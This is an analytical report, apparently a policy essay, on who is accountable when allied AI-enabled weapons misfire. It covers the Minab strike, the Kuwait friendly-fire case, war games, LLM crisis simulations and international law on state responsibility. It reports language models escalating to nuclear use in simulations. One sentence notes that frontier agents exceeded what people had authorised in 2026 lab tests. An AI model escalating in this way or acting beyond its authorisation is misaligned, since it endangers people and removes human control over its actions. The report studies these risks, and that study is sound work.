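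In July, The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relayed a CNN report in which three sources said that senior officials had, for the sake of "expediency", ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence. The Pentagon's target-development platform reportedly contained such alerts. If this is right, some of the software worked as it should have and officers overrode it.

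### Whether reliance on AI contributed

The first detailed reporting on the cause, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), appeared on 18 March and attributed the strike to human error rather than AI. It cited former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign. They said that the compound had probably been on a list of targets the United States had compiled over decades, and that people had failed to notice the new wall and entrance or to record what was publicly known about the school. AI at that time mostly helped to find unknown or moving targets, not fixed ones already on a list. Albergotti argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because a closer look at the images or a simple internet search could have revealed the school.

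Bloomberg also later reported that the record was outdated. According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, Bloomberg found that some Central Command staff relied too heavily on Maven because they expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Bloomberg attributed this finding to officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that no evidence showed its software was at fault.

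These accounts conflict less than their headlines suggest. People created the bad record and failed to correct it, and people may also have stopped looking for such errors because they expected the software to find them. On overreliance, Bloomberg's sources probably deserve more weight than Albergotti's, since Bloomberg's took part in the review and Albergotti's were partly describing how the military normally selects targets. But Bloomberg's sources are anonymous, and outsiders cannot check their claims until the Pentagon publishes the review. CNN's account makes overreliance harder to judge, because officers who dismissed an alert were not relying too heavily on the software.

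Palantir's reply also deserves serious consideration, whatever its commercial motive. If the company never promised that Maven would check its own sources, and the staff assumed that it did, then nobody was assigned to check them. After the strike, Palantir added features that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. One person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the features had already found some anomalies. This suggests that software might have helped prevent the strike, though it doesn't prove that these features would have caught this error.

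Albergotti's confidence in AI also needs some qualification. Software may do well at comparing old and new images of a known building, but recognising objects in general is harder. According to Pentagon figures published in 2024 and cited by Military Times, Maven was roughly 60% accurate, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30% in poor conditions. Maven may have improved since. The same article describes an experimental US Air Force targeting program that was right about 25% of the time in real conditions in 2021 while reporting 90% confidence. If State B's launcher had used that program, tracks would have met the 0.90 threshold even though about three in four labels were wrong.

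### What officials said about Minab

The United States and its ally Israel were both bombing Iran, so it was at first unclear which of them had hit the school. By 4 March, Michigan Public (2026) had reported an outside expert's judgement that an American strike was more likely than an Israeli one, given the location and the munitions. CBS News' *Iran says a girls' school was hit by a deadly air strike* then reported, from two sources, that Israeli forces had not been operating in the area. It also reported a preliminary American assessment that the United States was "likely" responsible, had not meant to hit the school and may have used outdated intelligence.

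On 11 March, The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) said the military's preliminary findings confirmed American responsibility. President Trump had suggested that week that another country could have fired the missile (TIME, 2026), although experts had identified fragments consistent with a Tomahawk, which Iran does not have. When The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) asked whether AI had played a role, Hegseth's office referred the newspaper to Central Command, which declined to comment because of the investigation.

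In a letter dated 12 March, more than 120 House Democrats asked whether the military had used Maven to identify the school as a target and, if so, whether a person had verified it. In July the Associated Press (2026) found that the administration had still not directly accepted blame, although an official said the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been struck. In October Bloomberg's sources said that senior officials planned to hold back the findings until after the midterm elections. The elections took place on 3 November, but the Pentagon had still not released the findings by 26 November, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026).

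Published death tolls differ, partly because some are early counts.

| Source | People killed | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| The Intercept and The Philadelphia Inquirer, 11 March | At least 175 | Most of them, per The Intercept |
| UN and Iranian officials, cited by Military Times | At least 168 | More than 100 under the age of 12 |
| UN fact-finding mission, cited by EconoTimes | 157 | 123 |
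| O'Connor, 26 November | 156 | 120 |

In an assessment updated in October, Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian casualties, also counted at least 157 people killed and at least 95 wounded. The later counts are close to one another, so the best current estimate of deaths seems to be in the high 150s. The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. The White House dismissed the UN Human Rights Council, to which the mission reports, saying it had done nothing for human rights.

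The strike does not appear to have caused an open dispute among America's allies over targeting software. The European governments that refused to let their bases be used objected to the war itself. They still have reason to care about what went wrong at Minab, because NATO has bought its own version of Maven and its members would supply much of the data.

### Three American fighters over Kuwait, 2026

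At about 7 a.m. local time on 2 March 2026, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15E fighters. All six crew members ejected and survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), released the same day, blamed "Kuwaiti air defenses" without specifying what kind, and noted that Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones were attacking at the time.

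The phrase made many people think of a ground-based missile battery. New Lines Magazine's *A 'Friendly Fire' Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) compared the incident with the Tornado case and said the general consensus favoured a Kuwaiti Patriot as the cause. But Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* had already reported on 3 March that surface-to-air fire was no longer the leading theory. It cited people familiar with the incident who suspected at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18, a crewed fighter.

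The War Zone's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* (2026) cited a Wall Street Journal report that one Kuwaiti jet had fired three missiles. The War Zone could not confirm this but thought it was consistent with the evidence. One F-15 had lost its tail fins and every crew member had survived, which suggested small missiles fired from behind rather than large ones fired from the ground.

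If that account is right, a pilot fired the missiles, and the incident provides very little evidence about automation. It is not known what the pilot's instruments showed or whether the F-15s were answering IFF challenges. A former American fighter pilot told Air & Space Forces Magazine that a pilot who gets no friendly reply should fly closer and identify the aircraft by sight, and that the lack of a reply alone is no reason to shoot. In 2003, the Patriot's software had counted the lack of a reply as evidence of a threat. The Kuwaiti pilot may have had more ways to check, but was also flying while drones were entering Kuwaiti airspace, one day after an Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers in the country.

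Kuwait acknowledged the incident at once, and Central Command thanked Kuwaiti forces for their support. The Kuwaiti military said that the two countries had taken "joint technical measures" but did not describe them. Central Command opened an investigation. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated on 5 October, still listed the three aircraft only as friendly-fire losses and gave no cause.

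### How close these cases come, and how long attribution took

None of these incidents was an unaccountable strategic decision as the first section defined it. The loss of the Tornado comes closest in how it happened, because preset criteria mislabelled the aircraft, the crew had a minute to decide and several organisations had contributed to the mistake. But the investigators knew which crew had fired and under which rules. The decision also did not commit the coalition to anything new, since both countries were already at war with Iraq and the victims belonged to an ally. With the same settings, the battery might have shot down a neutral country's aircraft flying a similar path without a working transponder, which would have been much closer to the three-state case.

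The Minab strike had far graver consequences but a simpler structure. American forces carried it out, and a chain of American officers reviewed the target. It did not bring the United States into the war, which had begun the same day. The problem concerns the second half of the definition, whether anyone has to answer for a decision. Lieutenant General Karen Gibson, a former intelligence director at Central Command, said in March that "a commander somewhere will ultimately be held responsible". Almost nine months after the strike, the Pentagon had not published the findings that would show who that was. Officials had their own reasons for not publishing them, and nothing in the public evidence suggests that the software made it impossible to establish who was responsible.

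In each case attribution was quick if it meant identifying whose weapon had fired, and slow if it meant explaining why.

| Incident | Identifying the state that fired | Publishing an official explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | Early in the investigation | Almost 14 months |
| Minab, 2026 | Hours for some Pentagon staff; 11 days for preliminary findings to reach the press | None after almost nine months |
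| F-15Es over Kuwait, 2026 | The same day | None in the congressional list seven months later |

The Tornado inquiry was easier because the two allies wanted the same answer and shared their evidence. A country outside the alliance whose aircraft had been shot down would have no right to the logs or the witnesses, and would be unlikely to wait a year before deciding what had happened. Iran's foreign ministry had called the Minab strike deliberate by 4 March, a week before the preliminary American findings became public. If B's launcher shot down a neutral aircraft, the allies could probably establish within hours that the missile was B's. But they would have to persuade an angry government that nobody had meant to fire at its aircraft long before they could explain whose threshold, data or configuration had caused the shot.

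## War games, experiments and surveys

There is no incident on record in which several allies disputed a shot that a machine took on its own, so evidence about how they might behave has to come from invented crises. People play the governments in some of these, and large language models, the kind of AI that runs chatbots, play them in others. Most of the crises concern rivals, and only a few give allies separate roles.

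### RAND's game about thinking machines

The game closest to the subject is in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), a report by the American research organisation RAND, and is set in a future East Asia full of autonomous systems. Its lead author, Yuna Huh Wong, writes in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that in the scenario China had become the region's dominant power and faced the United States, Japan and South Korea.

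The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese think tank, published a move-by-move account of the war game in December 2020. In the game, China left many battlefield decisions to AI, including a central decision support system called Laoshi, but still had many crewed ships and submarines. Japan and the United States kept people in charge of most decisions and relied more on uncrewed craft.

China opened by declaring that it would impose its will on the region. The United States responded with a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from Laoshi, but this had little effect because the carrier was so old-fashioned. The Americans and Japanese then held a large exercise around the Senkaku Islands with their ships' missile defences set to full autonomy, and China only watched. Next, China's AI sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The American players saw no point in this,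 and the blockade failed.

China turned to unrestricted submarine warfare and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. When the allies sent forces to hunt the submarines, China shot down their uncrewed aircraft. The allies decided this was unacceptable and sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths of the game. China replied with a full-scale missile attack on the allied fleet, which withdrew with damage and casualties. The American side would have considered attacking China's carriers if the game had continued.

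RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation. In the Sasakawa account, misreading seems to have contributed more. China may have thought attacking uncrewed machines carried little risk, while the allies saw a series of attacks they had to answer. The allies' decision to sink the submarine doesn't look like one a machine made in seconds. The game is therefore better evidence that people misjudge an adversary's machines than that a launcher might start a war before anyone can object.

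RAND's comparison of the two sides supports the same conclusion. RAND judged escalation less likely when people make the decisions and machines do most of the fighting, because there is time to think and there are fewer deaths to avenge. It judged the reverse, with machines deciding and people exposed to the consequences, more dangerous. But according to the Sasakawa account, the allies' caution let China choose when to escalate. An exposed ally may not want to accept that disadvantage for long, even if a more distant ally thinks the caution is sensible.

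The players also changed their systems' autonomy settings to signal resolve. Within an alliance, such signals could make a loose deployment threshold hard to reverse. Suppose State B switches its launcher to automatic fire to show it will not be intimidated. State A may want the setting changed back, but the adversary could take that as a sign that the alliance's resolve is weakening. B would have made a commitment that its allies must either support or visibly weaken.

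RAND's findings on trust between allies mostly concern whether one ally believes that another will defend it. Crewed forces may deter an enemy better than uncrewed ones, but allies may not see replacing crewed forces as a weaker commitment. RAND also warned that autonomous systems could affect Washington's ability to reassure its allies. Whether Tokyo would trust Washington's settings is a separate question, and neither RAND's summary nor the Sasakawa account reports a dispute about it. South Korea makes no move of its own in the Sasakawa account.

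Different players might have made different choices, and even many replays could miss a rare failure. Games are better at showing why players choose as they do. Wong values them because they show how differently people perceive the same events, and she mentions experts "shouting at each other".

A later game dealt more directly with rules for machines. Breaking Defense reported in March 2024 on a tabletop game by the Center for a New American Security and the Hoover Institution, two American research organisations. The expert players concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt new safety protocols for drones and uncrewed vessels even if China refused to join or cheated. They reasoned that the protocols would reduce the risk of accidents and algorithm-driven escalation. Their conclusion depends on the allies being able to agree on the protocols among themselves.

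### The Atlantic Council's Baltic attack

Kunertova's 2026 study, which the Atlantic Council conducted with NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist, relied on expert judgement more than on war-gaming. The researchers surveyed technology trends, interviewed experts, modelled scenarios and held an off-the-record workshop in Washington. They asked workshop participants to consider a notional attack in the Baltic region, intended to overwhelm NATO's defences with a large number of AI-enabled drones.

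Participants preferred diplomatic action and electronic warfare, which disrupts signals such as a drone's control link. Kinetic strikes came next, followed by cyber operations and directed-energy weapons such as lasers. Participants regarded a nuclear explosion designed to disable electronics as highly escalatory and politically unacceptable over NATO territory. The study concluded that escalation depends on the choice of target, the physical damage and the casualties, not on whether a weapon uses AI.

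This supports the sceptics. The country that lost its aircraft in the three-state case would care most that its crew was dead, and might react in much the same way if a person had fired. But the workshop participants had time to discuss how to respond to an attack, and did not have to decide what to do about a response that an ally's machine had already made.

The finding that AI adds no new kind of vulnerability is based on a comparison with existing cyber risks. Enemies already steal data, corrupt it, deceive sensors and cut communications. These attacks do more damage once an alliance depends on AI. Kunertova describes how mistakes also become more likely, because commanders have less time to think and poor data can cause errors in the software they rely on. Greater complexity also makes it harder to tell enemy interference from an ordinary malfunction.

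That last difficulty would make it harder to establish what caused a mistaken shot. B might suspect that someone had tampered with A's radar data, while A blamed B's classifier, and the two could argue for weeks in good faith. Even a perfectly secure network could contain conflicting national permissions.

### Language models in simulated crises

Language models let researchers run far more simulations, since they can play hundreds of crises without human experts. The studies that started the current debate date from 2024 and used models that are now old. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) summarises the best-known study, by Rivera and colleagues, in which five models played a 14-day crisis and chose from 27 actions, ranging from negotiation to starting a conflict. All five were prone to sudden escalation, in patterns the researchers could not predict. Lamparth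 and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. They found that the models could be more aggressive than the experts and that the models' choices shifted when the scenario changed.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, used newer models and longer games. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time.

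Each model filled 14 seats, counting both sides of the one game it played against itself. The table gives the share of those seats in which it reached each level.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic strike | Reached full strategic nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7%, by choice |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14%, both times by accident |

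No model chose any of the eight concession options. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. The deadlines came with particular scenarios, so Payne cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effects of those scenarios. The number of games is also small, and the 7% in the table represents a single game.

The accidents in Payne's simulation are its most relevant feature for studying an unauthorised shot. Occasionally the simulation replaced a model's chosen action with a more aggressive one, to represent miscommunication, unauthorised action or technical failure. It told that model about the accident but showed the opponent only the action. Both of GPT-5.2's full nuclear wars began with such an accident, although the model had already chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in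 the other.

Like the opponent in Payne's game, a country that lost an aircraft to B's launcher would have to judge the action without knowing the intention behind it. A and C might be worse off than the player in that game who knew that an accident had happened, because they might not know whether B had meant to fire. One of Payne's scenarios tested the credibility of an alliance, but the allies were only part of the story, and no player represented them.

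*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds et al., 2026) tested consistency on a much larger scale. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, which the researchers expanded into 9,514 prompts by varying the country making the decision and adding sentences that changed the framing. Eight models answered each prompt five times, for about 380,000 responses. In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that involved threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Nuclear use alone stayed below 2% for every model.

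All five answers matched for only 43% of the escalation prompts. For 24%, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. This inconsistency could cause allies to disagree even if they bought identical software and agreed on policy. In one scenario, Llama recommended threatening conventional force four times and using it once. If its true rates were 80% and 20%, and three allied staffs each asked it once, all three would get the same advice about 52% of the time.

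The choice of country mattered more than the framing. On average, models chose a nuclear option in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Some of this gap may reflect real differences in nuclear doctrine, since models sometimes cited policies such as China's pledge not to use nuclear weapons first. In an earlier benchmark, also described in *Managing Escalation*, models were most aggressive when they played the United States. The two tests used different questions and measures, so their results do not directly contradict each other, but either one alone gives a government little basis for choosing a model.

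Jensen and colleagues left present-day alliances out of their scenarios so that they could put different countries in the same position. Their fixed answers also don't include consulting an ally, sending a private signal or asking for more information, all of which a cautious official in State A might want to do. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of the escalation questions, models picked it 19% of the time, often to attach conditions to an option or combine several.

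Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, object to calling such studies war games, because war games study human judgement under pressure, while games between models produce evidence about models. They suggest that the models escalate partly because of their training data. Published writing on nuclear strategy focuses on threats and resolve, and governments exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons to deter others, but the training data seldom includes officials' private doubts.

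The objection holds for what the results can show about ministers and generals, but it is weaker where staffs use models to draft options. If a commander receives a list of options from a model that never suggests a concession, the model's tendencies can influence the commander's decision. Even then, researchers would need to test the actual system, with its own instructions and data. The actions AI agents take are also worth testing, as well as the advice models give, because frontier agents sometimes went beyond what people had authorised in laboratory tests in 2026.

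### Simulations that include several allies

Several studies include more than two countries, but that doesn't necessarily make them tests of an alliance. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026), a model responds to one prompt by choosing an economic, a security and a diplomatic action for each of five governments in each of two rounds. This is a poor way to study misunderstanding, because the same model decides for every government, so no government's plans are hidden from the others.

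*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) gave six countries separate agents, all run by the same model in any one simulation. The 90 simulations covered three models and three regions. All three models sometimes launched strikes on civilian objects, but Llama 3.1 averaged 3.47 such strikes per simulation and Gemini 2.5 averaged 0.90. The models also tolerated more civilian harm as a crisis went on, with the average harm score rising from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

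Drinkall's results suggest two problems that could arise in a coalition whose allies use different models, though he did not test one. Two allies might agree on the same limit for civilian harm and then receive very different target lists, because one had bought a model that proposed almost four times as many civilian strikes as the other's. An ally that checked its partner's system on the first day might also be wrong about what that system would recommend in the second week.

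The most direct simulation of conflict inside an alliance concerns Greenland, the Danish territory that President Trump has sought to acquire. In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (Adl and Williams, 2026), eight models played the United States, Denmark, Greenland, Canada, NATO and Russia in 3,604 games. All eight escalated more when the prompt presented an American acquisition as a real possibility. When the prompt emphasised international law and Greenland's right to self-determination, escalation fell almost to its starting level. The United States acquired Greenland peacefully in 1.9% of the games.

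This does test several allies, and it addresses an important weakness of alliances, which is that each member would rather someone else confront the strongest member. But the dispute is about a government's deliberate policy, so nobody has to work out who authorised a machine's action. NATO is also a single player, so most of its members cannot disagree with one another. A few sentences in the prompt changed the results greatly, which is a further reason not to treat the percentages as forecasts.

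Human simulations offer better evidence of how allied officials argue. The United States Studies Centre's *US-Australia-Japan strategic cooperation in the Indo-Pacific* describes an exercise in which teams representing the three countries faced crises in more than one region. The exercise revealed possible disagreements over how much risk to accept and where to send resources. All three teams wanted to involve other countries or institutions, which might have brought support but would have taken time.

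The United States Studies Centre's *Grey zone games* draws lessons from a 2025 simulation with the same three countries. It recommends that they develop rules of engagement and command structures that can accommodate allies who want a larger role beside the United States. It also proposes a joint task force to coordinate public messages and the release of evidence in a crisis. This could help after a mistaken shot, when the three governments might otherwise publish conflicting accounts. These exercises put human allies in separate teams but were not designed to test an autonomous launcher on a shared network.

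### Trust in machines, among officials and the public

Officers who approve a machine's recommendation may rely on it too heavily, a tendency known as automation bias. Horowitz and Kahn (2024) studied this in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants tried to identify aircraft and could change their answers after advice from a person or an AI system. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to trust it too much, and this tendency levelled off among people who knew more.

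A short introductory course could therefore make operators more trusting without making them better judges. Allies that train their crews differently might also respond differently to the same classifier, even under the same rules. But the participants were members of the public, and waiting put no lives at risk. The Patriot crew of 2003 had thorough training, which taught them to trust their system. An experiment on the public can identify a tendency without showing how strong it is in a crew with a particular drill and a minute to decide.

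Other experiments suggest that automation may be attractive because it takes a decision out of human hands. Payne cites work by Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) indicating that automated systems may make nuclear threats more credible for this reason. RAND's players used autonomy settings in a similar way. The same lack of human control would alarm an ally, which could no longer count on talking the threatening government out of carrying out its threat.

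Opinion surveys give some idea of the political trouble an autonomous shot might cause. In the survey that Lin-Greenberg cited, opposition to lethal autonomous weapons was 20 points higher in Germany than in the United States. A German government might therefore find it harder to defend an ally's mistaken shot, whatever its lawyers thought. The figures date from 2020 or earlier, before the wars in Ukraine and Iran made military AI far more familiar, and opinion may have moved in either direction since.

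Official attitudes are shifting. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reported in June that British defence officials were considering dropping a requirement that humans always choose targets, and that other NATO countries were debating similar changes. That requirement sounds stricter than Britain's published policy, which accepts limits set in advance. One official told the Financial Times that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop". If governments loosen their rules faster than voters change their minds, they may manage to agree on a common threshold in peacetime but struggle to defend it after an accident.

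Asking about autonomous weapons in general also reveals little about support for a specific use. Someone who opposes machines that hunt soldiers may support one that intercepts a missile aimed at their city. It would be more useful to give respondents the three-state case, vary whether a person or a machine fired and which ally owned the launcher, and ask whether their government should stand by that ally. Even then, survey answers would not predict how people would react to a real threat of war.

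### The missing experiment

None of these studies connects the systems of several allies with conflicting national thresholds and then examines who authorised a shot. An exercise could do this with three teams of serving officers and legal advisers, each in its own room and following the rules of State A, B or C. The organisers would show the teams a mixture of simulated missiles and neutral aircraft and make the classifier mislabel some of the aircraft.

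To separate the effect of autonomy from that of conflicting rules, the organisers would need four versions, all with the same 25 seconds to decide.

| | A human operator fires | The launcher fires by itself |
|---|---|---|
| **The three states share one rule** | Shows how often people make the mistake anyway | Shows what autonomy adds |
| **Their rules conflict** | Shows what the conflict adds | Shows whether autonomy makes the conflict worse |

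The most important measurement would come just after a mistaken shot, before the teams could talk or compare logs. Each team would write down who had authorised the shot and whether its own government accepted responsibility. If nobody accepted responsibility and the teams named different states, the exercise would have produced a small-scale example of an unaccountable decision. The organisers would then give the teams the logs and time how long they took to agree on what had happened. A separate group playing ministers would decide whether to support B, publicly distance themselves from it or disconnect A's radar.

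Some of the coalitions should learn one another's thresholds beforehand. The exercise could then show whether disclosure prevents the mistake or only helps the teams explain it. Regularly rehearsing such disagreements might also be a useful reform, but this exercise would be designed to measure them.

The organisers should assign teams to the versions at random, so that one unusually cautious player doesn't determine the result. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* used a randomised design in early 2023 for crisis games that varied what experienced players knew about a rival's use of AI.

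The main obstacle is the number of people required. Suppose disputes over authorisation occurred in 20% of games with a human operator and 60% with an autonomous launcher. By the usual statistical standards, the organisers would need about 23 games of each kind to have a good chance of detecting the difference. With three teams of four in each game, that is 552 places to fill for two of the four versions. If the rates were 50% and 60%, they would need almost 390 games of each kind, which no alliance is likely to pay for.

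Language models could fill those seats cheaply, but as Panda and Reddie argue, the results would show how the models behave, not how officers do. Their suggestion of using models to help write and check scenarios is more promising. Models could search thousands of combinations of tracks, thresholds and delays for cases where the three states' rules conflict, and the officers could spend their limited time on the most revealing ones.

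## Which state answers in law

If B's launcher destroyed a neutral country's aircraft, that country could make a legal claim without first finding out who had authorised the shot. Under international law, a state is responsible for what its armed forces do, even when nobody approved it, so B would be the obvious defendant. A and C might also be responsible, depending mostly on what they knew and controlled. No state would have to pay unless the shot was unlawful.

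### From the launcher to the state

Because a machine cannot breach a treaty or owe compensation, the law attributes its acts to the state whose forces use it. The main rules of attribution are in the *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001) of the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. Courts treat many of the articles as customary law, which binds states through their general practice, although the articles are not a treaty.

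Under these articles, a state commits a wrongful act when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations. Article 4 treats the conduct of any state organ, including the armed forces, as conduct of the state. If B's soldiers switch on the launcher, B is responsible for what it fires at, even if no person chose or ordered the engagement, just as it would be for a mine they had laid. Under Article 7, B is still responsible if its soldiers exceeded their authority or disobeyed orders.

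A court may not need to know who fired a weapon to hold a state responsible. In July 2025, the European Court of Human Rights held Russia responsible for the loss of Malaysia Airlines flight MH17, which a missile destroyed over eastern Ukraine in 2014 with 298 people on board. The judges did not decide who had fired the missile, because Russia was responsible both for its own troops and for the separatists it backed. They thought whoever fired had probably mistaken the airliner for a military aircraft, but they still found a breach because Russia had done nothing to verify the target.

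### Lending, helping and sharing

B might argue that it had lent its battery to C. Under Article 6, when one state places an organ at another's disposal, the borrower is responsible for what the organ does while exercising the borrower's authority. According to the commission's commentary, the organ must act under the borrower's exclusive direction and control. Coalition forces seldom meet this test, and B's battery probably would not, since B kept full command of the launcher and set the firing threshold.

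A's position depends on Article 16, on aid or assistance. A state that helps another commit a wrongful act is responsible for its help if it knows the circumstances of the act and the act would also be wrongful if the helper committed it. The help must have contributed significantly to the act but need not have been essential. The commentary adds that the helper must have meant to facilitate the act, a condition the article doesn't contain. Lawyers still argue over whether near-certain knowledge is enough to meet that condition.

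Germany's Federal Court of Justice considered a similar problem in 2006, in a case about NATO's 1999 bombing of a bridge at Varvarin, Serbia, which killed ten people. German aircraft had not dropped the bombs, but relatives of the dead argued that Germany should have objected to the target. The court rejected the claim, partly because German officials had not known the details of the attack and could assume that their allies would carry it out lawfully. This reasoning gives an ally a legal incentive not to ask about its partners' operations. If A never learned how B's classifier treated neutral aircraft, its ignorance would help its defence.

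Knowledge is easier to show when a state helps by providing an airbase, because the host government knows which war the aircraft are going to, though it may not know their targets. In June 2026 Iran accused NATO of complicity in the American war against it, according to the Dominican Republic Post's *Iran accuses NATO of 'complicity' in US war* (2026). NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, had said that 4,000 to 5,000 American aircraft took off from European bases during six weeks of fighting. Iran would still have to show that the war, or a particular attack, was unlawful. A host that had allowed only defensive flights would also have a stronger case than one that had set no limits.

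National courts sometimes apply tests that are easier to meet than Article 16. Castanet's *Dutch high court orders government to reevaluate license* reports that the Dutch Supreme Court told the government to reconsider exports of F-35 fighter parts to Israel. The minister had to ask whether there was a "clear risk" of serious violations, which is easier to establish than knowledge of a violation. The government's lawyers said a ban would be pointless because the United States would deliver the parts anyway. A could similarly argue that another ally's radar would have tracked the aircraft, but that would not excuse A under Article 16.

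Some duties apply even to a state that has given no help. In March 2026 the Brussels Court of Appeal considered whether Belgium had done enough to prevent Israeli violations in Gaza. The Brussels Times' *War in Gaza* (2026) reports that, according to the organisations that brought the case, the court found Belgium at fault for not doing everything reasonably in its power. The ruling concerned a serious risk of genocide and grave breaches of the Geneva Conventions, which are far more serious than a single mistaken shot. But it suggests that if an ally had watched a partner's system fail repeatedly, having supplied nothing would not be a sufficient defence.

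If several states are responsible for the same wrongful act, Article 47 lets the injured country pursue each of them, provided it does not recover more than it lost. If the loss of the aircraft and the deaths of its crew justified compensation of $100 million, the neutral country could pursue B and C separately but recover no more than $100 million in total. C could not avoid responsibility by blaming B. The article contains no formula for dividing the compensation between them.

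Since 1954, the International Court of Justice has refused to decide a claim if it would first have to judge the conduct of a state that is not a party to the case. A claim that A assisted B's wrongful act requires a finding against B, so if B had not accepted the court's jurisdiction, the claim against A would probably fail. In 1992, however, the court let Nauru sue Australia alone over phosphate mining, although Britain and New Zealand had administered the island jointly with Australia. The neutral country would therefore do better to accuse each state of its own breach than to accuse A of helping with B's.

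### Effective control

Troops may also serve an international organisation. Article 7 of the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on the responsibility of international organizations, with commentaries* (2011) makes an organisation responsible for a borrowed unit's conduct if it exercises effective control over that conduct. The test, which courts have applied unevenly, concerns actual control of the particular act, so a NATO commander's formal title would do little to determine whether NATO is responsible.

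The first major case began in Kosovo in March 2000, when boys playing near Mitrovica found unexploded cluster bomblets from NATO's air war. One exploded, killing Gadaf Behrami and blinding his brother. Their father brought a complaint against France, whose troops led the multinational brigade in the area. Ruzhdi Saramati separately complained that the NATO-led force had detained him unlawfully. In 2007 the European Court of Human Rights rejected both complaints in *Behrami and Saramati*. It reasoned that the UN Security Council had kept "ultimate authority and control" over the mission, so the conduct was attributable to the UN, over which the court had no jurisdiction.

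The result left the families with nobody to sue. Its account of control was also weak, because the Security Council had no part in deciding which bomblets French soldiers cleared. The commission makes this criticism in its commentary, saying that operational control matters more than ultimate control in determining who was behind a particular act.

In *Al-Jedda* (2011) the same court reached a different result. British troops had held Hilal Al-Jedda in Basra for more than three years without charge, and Britain argued that his detention was attributable to the UN, which had authorised the multinational force in Iraq. The judges found that Britain was responsible because the Security Council had neither effective control nor ultimate authority over the force. They distinguished *Behrami* without overruling it. They added that UN authorisation had not stopped the soldiers' acts from being attributable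 to the countries that sent them, which left open whether an act could be attributable to both the UN and a state.

Dutch courts have accepted that the same conduct can be attributed to both a state and an international organisation. In July 1995, a Dutch battalion serving with UN peacekeepers at Srebrenica made Bosnian Muslim men leave its compound, and Bosnian Serb forces killed them. Hasan Nuhanović, a UN interpreter who lost his family, sued the Dutch state, as did relatives of Rizo Mustafić, the battalion's electrician. The Hague Court of Appeal ruled in 2011 that effective control depends on who had the power to prevent the conduct as well as who gave a specific instruction. The Dutch Supreme Court upheld the judgment in 2013 and confirmed that international law allows this dual attribution.

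A larger group, the Mothers of Srebrenica, won a more limited victory. The Rechtbank Den Haag (2014), the district court in The Hague, held the state liable because the battalion had helped to deport men from the compound. The appeal court later put the state's share of the loss at 30%, which the Supreme Court reduced to 10% in 2019. The Supreme Court estimated that the men, about 350 in all, would have had a one-in-ten chance of surviving if the Dutch had let them stay. Even when attribution is clear, a court may award little if it thinks the harm would probably have happened anyway.

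The power to prevent is a promising test for an autonomous launcher, but the answer depends on which moment a court examines. During the last 25 seconds, perhaps only B's crew could have stopped the shot, and perhaps nobody could. The evening before, B could have raised its threshold, C could have told the network to hold fire, and A could have cut its radar feed. The Srebrenica judges examined a period of days in which Dutch officials were making decisions. If a court looked equally far back here, it could find that all three governments had some power to prevent the shot. But A's power to cut its own feed is hardly the same as control over B's weapon, and the Dutch rulings do not extend that far.

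### What A, B and C would argue

The neutral country must first show a breach. It would argue that the alliance used force against an aircraft that was not attacking anyone. C would reply that its forces acted in self-defence against what looked like a missile. In a 2003 judgment on American attacks on Iranian oil platforms, the International Court of Justice called the requirement that self-defence be necessary "strict and objective". That wording favours the neutral country, because no missile existed. Some lawyers nevertheless think an honest and reasonable mistake should excuse a state.

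In the closest precedent, the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter in 1988 and shot it down, killing 290 people. Iran sued, but the two governments settled in 1996 before any ruling. The United States paid $61.8 million for the victims without accepting legal liability.

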